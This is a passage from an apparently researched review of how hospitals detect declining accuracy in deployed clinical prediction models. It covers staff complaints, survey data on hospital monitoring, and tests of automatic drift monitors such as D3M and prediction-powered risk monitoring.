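The operator's main advantage is being able to pool cases, but a data team has to wait for outcomes and may not know why a number has changed. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital system with about ten variables for blood pressure, depending on the type of measurement and the patient's position. If readings in one of them suddenly stopped because the ward had bought new monitors, a nurse would know the reason, but the data team might see only missing data.

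Users can also notice that a model has become less useful even though its accuracy is unchanged, for example when a new ward routine makes its predictions arrive too late. Davis, Embí and Matheny see user reports as a stopgap for abrupt faults that nobody planned for, such as a model still reading data from an old field after a software update. They expect automatic monitoring to be better at detecting gradual changes, though it may raise an alarm over a difference too small to matter to patients.

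People can report a model's errors only if they know the model exists. Drawing on a workshop and calls with health-system leaders, developers and regulators, Joyce, Economou and Silcox warn in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) that staff are not always aware of the AI tools in their work, so they may blame an error on something else or fail to report it. Patients and families are often the first to notice ordinary safety problems, but they rarely see these tools. The paper doesn't include counts of how many participants described each problem, so readers can't tell from it how common any of them is.

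### How complaints lose their force

An operator has some reason to treat one complaint as an anecdote. On the example ward, 10% of flags are wrong at launch and 60% are wrong after alarming signs lose their meaning. Even at launch, any 20 flags have an 88% chance of including at least one wrong one, so a report of a single wrong flag is almost as likely from a sound model as from a failing one.

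The number of complaints is more informative. If nurses report one in ten of the wrong flags they see, 100 flags will produce an average of one complaint at launch and six after the shift. An operator who answers each complaint separately, on the grounds that every model makes mistakes, could miss this increase. Joyce and colleagues recommend tracking errors and near misses together to find patterns, and suggest a simple button for marking outputs that look wrong. Some health systems already require a specialist to review any safety report that may involve an AI tool.

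Counting complaints works only if people keep making them. If the nurses get tired of reporting and mention only one wrong flag in 60, they will make one complaint per 100 flags from the failing model, the same rate as for the sound model.

Workarounds can remove the evidence in the same way. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a time, and nurses can't notice or report whether an alert they never saw was right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting with version 2 of Epic's model in one health system and found that the model's AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A likely reason is that patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, and muting those also silenced the useful alerts that followed.

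An operator could instead watch how staff respond to alerts, but those responses depend on many things besides the model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. A rate that low has little room to fall if the model gets worse.

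### How many hospitals check

The most detailed national figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The table covers the 1,587 responding hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
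| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share that checked the accuracy of all or most models had risen from 63% in 2023. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports nearly identical percentages, apparently from the same survey, so it adds little independent support.

These survey answers probably overstate how many hospitals would catch a decline, because hospitals reported on their own practice and a single evaluation soon after launch counts the same as monthly checks. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. Nearly one in five respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch.

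Evidence from 2026 suggests that the task of monitoring is growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which produces text such as consultation notes, in 2025. This was more than twice the share in 2024. The paper covers adoption and use, not monitoring. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes significant gaps in how health systems validate AI and measure its success, but the underlying survey reached only a little over two dozen leaders. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees now approve tools almost everywhere, but that it is unclear who checks for drift 18 months later.

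### Who has to act

A complaint or a poor audit result helps patients only if someone has the authority and skill to respond. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. One group may catch what another misses, and banks deliberately have front-line staff, risk managers and auditors check their models. But each group may assume that another is dealing with the problem, and Joyce and colleagues write that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking in practice.

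Hospitals also depend on outside suppliers. In the 2024 survey, 80% used predictive AI from the company that supplied their patient-record software. The staff who receive a complaint about such a model may be unable to inspect or retrain it. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend that each purchased tool have an owner inside the hospital who understands the technology.

Poddar and colleagues advise finding an "operational home" for a model, a team that keeps it running and can call on people to deal with drift. They accept that this arrangement may cover only the initial project, such as a pilot. A slow decline could easily begin after the project ends. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive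 monitoring.

Stanford Health Care has tried to decide in advance how to respond when an AI system goes wrong. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, 2025) describes a framework in use there that links monitoring to specific actions and supports decisions to update, modify or retire a system. Such arrangements plausibly shorten delays, but none of these accounts compares response times at hospitals where responsibility is clear with those at hospitals where it is unclear.

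### Declines that leave no report

Incident reports are a biased sample because a decline that nobody notices produces no report, and even a known fault may stay private. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical problems like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely disclose them.

The bias also affects which kinds of decline seem typical. Suppose 50 declines cause a surge of alerts and 50 do not, and staff notice 40 of the first group but only five of the second. If organisations publish the same share of the noticed cases from each group, 89% of the published cases will involve a surge. Readers could conclude that most declines are easy to see, when half are not. Published detection delays will also be too short on average, since they leave out declines that nobody has found yet.

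Some declines would go undetected even in a later audit. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. It also found that the updated Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. A hospital with no local baseline that measured an AUC of 0.82 today could not tell whether its model had declined or had always performed at that level.

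To estimate how many declines users miss, researchers would have to choose deployed models whether or not anyone had complained about them, measure their performance over time, and ask staff what they had noticed. Kolla and colleagues measured one model this way, but they used records and did not interview the people who used its scores.

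## Tests of automatic monitors when outcomes are scarce

People don't complain about a decline they haven't noticed, so several research teams have built software that checks for declines automatically. If outcomes came back promptly, the software could run a CUSUM test. When they come back late or rarely, it has to use substitutes such as the model's inputs, its uncertainty, or a small sample of cases whose outcomes someone has looked up.

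### Comparing new cases with old ones

An input monitor compares recent cases with older ones and raises an alarm if the two samples differ by more than chance would explain. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The model they monitored checks each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

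An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so the software first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. One monitor used 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images. Another used the model's own 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. The software then measured the distance between the old and new samples with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It shuffled the X-rays between the samples many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large, and reported drift if this happened less than 5% of the time.

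The researchers used the arrival of covid-19 as a natural test. They compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them, and repeated the comparison as they moved both periods forward in time. The combined monitor detected the start and end of the first wave, with some delay. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, hardly changed.

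The monitor therefore correctly detected a change in the images, but its alarm did not indicate a loss of accuracy on the 14 findings. The change may still have been harmful, because the AUC could not show whether the model failed to recognise a new disease. The true labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort such labels.

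Each simulated test replaced part of the new sample with patients from a single group. Each sample had 4,000 X-rays. The last column, calculated from the published shares, shows how much each group's share had grown when the combined monitor detected the change.

| Group added | Usual share of patients | Part of sample replaced | Group's share when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
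| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 73% |
| Hospital inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |

Adding older patients changes little when most patients are already old, which explains part of the difference. But the monitor detected a five-point rise in young patients and needed an 11-point rise in older ones, so the images of young patients were probably more distinctive. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern and warn that such monitors may protect some patient groups better than others.

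When the researchers added men, the monitor needed samples of 4,000 X-rays, with 40% of them replaced, to report drift. With samples of 500, it reported no drift at any level of replacement. At the average rate in the dataset, this hospital system would take about a month to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a small clinic would take far longer.

The AUC stayed stable in most of these simulations too. When more patients came from one hospital site, the accuracy measures averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more but were noisy.

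### Why harmless changes set off alarms

The population stability index (PSI), a common input monitor in banking, makes the problem easy to calculate. It divides cases into groups and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift. On the example ward, if the share of patients with alarming signs doubles from 20% to 40% and the share with calm signs falls from 70% to 50%, the PSI is 0.21. This would trigger an alert, although the model still gets 87 of 100 predictions right. If alarming signs instead stop predicting the outcome, the PSI is zero even though the model gets only 77 right.

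Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this limitation on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. When he altered the outcomes but not the inputs, none of his four measures changed. The measures depend only on inputs, so this test checks the software but adds no new finding.

More data does not prevent harmless alarms, because a significance test measures the evidence that two samples differ at all. With enough cases, it will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every test of one common type was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

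Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so their results don't show how often a hospital would have to investigate.

They defend input monitoring mainly as a prompt to collect outcomes, but one of their examples shows how it can also help a hospital that already collects them. Each month, the hospital checks a triage tool on 90 men and 10 women, the usual mix of its patients. The tool's alerts are wrong for seven of the men and two of the women, or 9% overall. If women come to make up 90% of patients and the hospital keeps the same sample, its check will still show 9%, while the true figure, at the same error rates for men and women, will be about 19%. An input monitor would show that the sample no longer matches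 the patients.

### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

In the covid-19 test, both periods moved forward together. This works for a sudden change, but a slow one can become part of the baseline. Suppose mixed patients on the ward rise from 10% to 40% over 30 months, replacing calm ones at one percentage point a month. Accuracy falls from 87% to 78%. Two 30-day periods with a month between them differ by two points, so the PSI never exceeds 0.004. It would reach 0.58 if current patients were compared with those at launch.

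A moving baseline also ends the alarm after a sudden change. Once both of the periods being compared come after the change, they match again, even if the model is still performing badly. An operator who sees the alarm stop could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

A fixed baseline avoids this, but it becomes outdated. Solozobov compared 11 years of loans with a fixed early period and combined his four measures into one severity score. Natural drift alone pushed the score to its maximum in later periods, so a new problem could not raise it further. He could still use the separate measures to distinguish the input changes he added from natural drift, but only because he could compare the same loans with and without those changes. An operator can't make that comparison. Keeping both a fixed and a recent baseline is more practical, but it requires more tests and produces more false alarms.

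### Measuring disagreement instead of difference

Nguyen and colleagues designed their monitor, D3M, to stay silent when inputs change but accuracy does not. It works in three stages:

1. During training, the developers give the model a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The model's normal prediction comes from the average over this range.
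2. Before launch, the software draws a batch of old cases and generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers to it. It calculates how often each set disagrees with the model's normal predictions and keeps the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn what is normal.
3. After launch, it does the same for each batch of new cases. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is in the top 10% of the rates recorded before launch.

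None of these steps needs outcomes from after launch, and the last doesn't need the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

In the version tested, the software picks each alternative answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so the disagreement rate largely measures how unsure the model is. If the ward model gives a patient a 40% risk of deteriorating, about 40% of the alternative answers will be "will deteriorate", which disagrees with the model's normal prediction. The table compares average disagreement with the PSI for the three shifts on the ward.

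| | At launch | More alarming patients | More mixed patients | Alarming signs lose meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls in 100 | 87 | 87 | 78 | 77 |
| PSI | 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Average disagreement | 13% | 13% | 22% | 13% |

Disagreement is the better guide here because it responds to the harmful rise in mixed patients and not to the harmless rise in alarming ones. It does not help when alarming signs stop indicating danger. Its success with mixed patients also depends on the model's risk estimates being accurate initially.

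The guarantee behind D3M, which assumes a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes, applies to an idealised version that searches every alternative model instead of sampling a few thousand sets of answers. For that version, the number of new cases needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to

1 / (rise in disagreement − 2 × the model's original error rate)²

The rise here means the largest rise in disagreement among alternative models that fit the old data about as well. For a model with a 13% error rate, disagreement would have to rise by more than 26 percentage points for this formula to guarantee anything. D3M may still work when the rise is smaller, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which the alternatives already disagree so much on old data that a harmful shift doesn't stand out. The detection rate is then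 little higher than the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

They tested D3M on three public datasets in which accuracy was known to fall. The table shows how often it raised an alarm.

| Cases per batch | Heart disease, other hospitals | Everyday photographs, new collection | Tissue slides, another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
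| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Detectron, an older disagreement monitor, did about as well or better with 50 cases, detecting 82%, 83% and 96% of the shifts. But it has to retrain models on each new batch and needs the original training data.

These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected declines, which a hospital can't do before a decline has happened. They also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unseen old data. A hospital could apply the same check before launch, but it would have to discard the versions of the monitor that failed. The rates still varied widely among the accepted runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 cases.

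A false-alarm rate of 10% per batch also produces more frequent false alarms when batches are smaller. A ward with 20 patients a day would fill a batch of 200 every ten days and have a false alarm about every 100 days. With batches of 50, it would have one about every 25 days.

All three public tests switched abruptly from old to new data. The researchers also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 and followed it in half-year steps to 2021. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They then simulated a harmful shift by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixing in patients over 85. D3M detected the shift, but so did every other method they tried, including ordinary input tests.

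D3M has therefore passed a test on a slow but harmless natural shift and several tests on sudden, harmful ones, but it has not yet been tested on a slow, harmful shift. Its baseline is fixed at launch, so slow drift can't become part of the baseline unless the operator recalibrates the monitor on recent cases.

### Correcting guessed outcomes with a few true ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring can detect a change in what the inputs mean, because Zhang and colleagues correct a second model's guesses with a few true outcomes. At each step, they calculate

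estimated error rate = true error rate on labelled cases + η × (guessed error rate on unlabelled cases − guessed error rate on labelled cases)

The guessed error rate is the share of cases in which the deployed model disagrees with the second model. The number η sets how much weight the guesses get. If η is zero, the monitor uses only the true outcomes. The software adjusts η as it runs, giving the guesses less weight when they have predicted the true errors poorly.

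The software averages these estimates over all steps since launch. It then subtracts a safety margin to get a lower bound on the model's average error rate, and raises an alarm when

lower bound since launch > upper bound on original error rate + tolerance

The tolerance is the rise in errors that the operator will accept. The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, and it accounts for the software checking after every step. In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime. In a separate test with 15% allowed for the lower bound, the observed rate stayed below 15% throughout.

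The upper bound on the original error rate can also delay detection. A standard formula for its margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of labelled cases from before launch and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 points. A measured error rate of 13% then has an upper bound of 16.9%, so the monitor could not confirm a rise to 16%. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter bound, but it also requires enough labelled cases from before launch.

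In the main experiments, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The table compares this monitor with one that uses only the labelled cases.

| Simulated decline | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with guesses | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with slowly increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model, from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

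The guesses covered 15 extra cases per label but cut the delay by only about 20% in one test and 12% in the other. Better guesses shortened the delay more. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and at step 450 with the strongest. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm on the noisy photographs during the test.

The delay in the photograph test was 160 steps. A ward that looked up one outcome in 16 would take about four months to go through that many steps, and it would also have to wait for the outcomes.

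Both simulated and sudden declines set off this monitor, and it has an advantage for slow ones because its baseline, the original error rate, is fixed. But its use of an average since launch creates another problem. Suppose the ward model works well for n cases, its error rate then jumps by 10 points, and the tolerance is 5 points. After s more cases, the average has risen by

10 × s / (n + s) points

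The average error rate rises by 5 points only once the model has been failing for as long as it had worked well. A model that had worked well for two years could therefore fail for another two before its average crossed the limit, even if the hospital knew every outcome. If errors instead rose steadily from launch, the current error rate would be 10 points too high by the time the average was 5 points too high.

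An operator could restart the average every three months, but each restart would bring a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is at most 25% per period and the periods are independent, up to 68% of years would have at least one false alarm. Lowering the 25% limit would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay in detecting a real change.

### Predicting errors and betting on change

Amoukou and colleagues (2024) also track average error over time, but without using outcomes recorded after launch. According to Solozobov, they replace the true error with the output of an error estimator, a second model trained to predict where the first will be wrong. On the ward, such an estimator might learn that the model is wrong for 10% of calm, 40% of mixed and 10% of alarming patients. It would correctly predict more errors when mixed patients became common, and would not predict more after a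 harmless rise in alarming patients.

Like D3M, it would miss the change in what alarming signs mean, because its predictions would also be out of date. Its limit on false alarms depends on the kind of calibration assumption that Zhang and colleagues criticise. A slow decline would not change the original baseline, but the average would understate the decline because it includes the early good performance.

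Prinster and colleagues (2025) use weighted conformal test martingales, which work like a series of bets. The software starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that each new case will look unusual compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so software that raises an alarm when the dollar grows to $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. "Conformal" refers to ranking each case by how unusual it is, and the weights allow for a changing mix of cases.

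Solozobov reports that these monitors adapt to mild covariate shifts, detect harmful shifts quickly, and can distinguish a concept shift from an extreme covariate shift. They still need outcome labels to identify a concept shift. The adaptation should reduce alarms over harmless changes, but it could also prevent alarms over harmful ones. If mixed patients slowly replace calm ones on the ward, each step is a mild covariate shift, but accuracy eventually falls by nine points.

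### Telling changed patients from faulty data

Even a correct drift alarm does not show whether the patients have changed or the computer has started to record them wrongly, as happened with families on the Allegheny child-welfare hotline. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell the two causes apart.

Suppose a faulty laboratory feed makes half the ward's alarming patients look calm, so the records now show 80 calm, 10 mixed and 10 alarming patients per 100. If the data team assumes that the patients themselves have changed and reweights its old results to match the new mix, it will estimate that 87 of every 100 calls are right. Only 79 are, because the model fails to flag the ten alarming patients who look calm, and nine of them deteriorate.

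Leest and colleagues would instead copy the fault onto old cases with known outcomes. The team would make half the alarming patients in those records look calm, run the model, and count its correct calls. The model makes 79 correct calls per 100 with the fault and 87 without it, so repairing the feed should gain eight correct calls per 100. If the patients had also changed, the team would reweight the old cases, using only information that the fault had not affected.

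A monitor that assumes the wrong cause for a change in the data can estimate a model's performance less accurately than one that assumes performance has not changed. In an example about customers leaving a music service, Leest and colleagues simulated a failed database link that set many customers' activity to zero. Reweighting misjudged the model's F1 score by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change in performance. A method that assumed the data were faulty had an error of only 0.05, but its error rose to 0.41 when customers' behaviour had actually changed.

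The wider tests used 12 public datasets with different mixes of people and three with dated records of subscriptions, trips and loans. The dated records contained natural changes over time, but the researchers added the data faults themselves. Estimating both causes together generally gave better results than assuming only one.

The main tests assume that engineers have already identified the fault and recorded how it altered the data. They also assume that the remaining information captures any change in the patients, so the method can't detect a new relation between signs and outcomes. Slow drift can't become part of the baseline as long as the team keeps the same old cases. But those cases may eventually include too few patients like today's, and reweighting can't make up for kinds of patient they don't include.

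### What an alarm leaves to people

All of these teams ran their monitors on stored or simulated data, so the results don't show how hospital staff would respond to an alarm. Staff would first have to decide whether the alarm was real. Suppose harmful shifts affect one batch in 20, and a monitor detects 99% of them with a 10% false-alarm rate, which was D3M's best result with batches of 200. In 1,000 batches, the monitor would raise about 50 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

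A small sample of outcomes would make it much easier to tell real declines from false alarms. After each alarm, the data team could review 100 random patients and confirm a decline if the model was wrong for 18 or more of them. The ward model is wrong for an average of 13 patients in 100 at launch and 22 in 100 after the rise in mixed patients. The team would confirm about 43 of the 50 real declines and nine of the 95 false alarms. The chance that a decline was real would rise from about one in three after an alarm alone to about five in six after the review confirmed it.

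By the earlier calculation for a nurse who is right 80 times in 100 on her own, a warning that makes her stop using the model is worthwhile only if the team is at least 78% sure of this decline. The team would be far less sure than that after an unchecked alarm, and would just reach 78% after the review. The data team and the person responsible for the model should still hear about the alarm at once, since they have to arrange the review.

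Nguyen and colleagues suggest logging alarms for data staff or a governance committee to review periodically. This limits interruptions, but waiting for a committee that meets every three months could add far more time than the monitor saves. Leest and colleagues mention switching to a fallback and warning everyone who uses the predictions, a response better suited to a large, confirmed failure.

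The right response also depends on the cause. If a laboratory feed is broken, engineers should repair it, since retraining on the faulty records could build the fault into the model. If alarming signs no longer predict outcomes as they did, the team can retrain on recent outcomes, as long as treatment has not distorted those outcomes. Retraining would not help with the rise in mixed patients, because no rule based on the same signs would do better. The hospital could use the model only for calm and alarming patients and ask nurses to judge the mixed ones. It should withdraw the model if staff would do better without it and no repair is likely soon.

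Solozobov proposes a graded response for lenders, ranging from more manual reviews and a more cautious policy to a committee review or a full return to an earlier system. This is sensible when the evidence is uncertain. But his severity score rises with the number of input measures that cross their limits, so a harmless change in many inputs could trigger a stronger response than a harmful change that doesn't affect the inputs. The steps would be easier to justify if they depended on the error rate in a sample of cases with known outcomes.

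Kore and colleagues say that hospitals need guidance on what to do after an alarm, and that no trustworthy automatic method yet explains what caused the drift. If staff can't find a cause, they may be tempted to accept the new data as normal and reset the monitor. Repeated resets would turn a fixed baseline into a moving one. Before each reset, the team should check accuracy on recent outcomes and compare it with accuracy both at launch and at the last reset.
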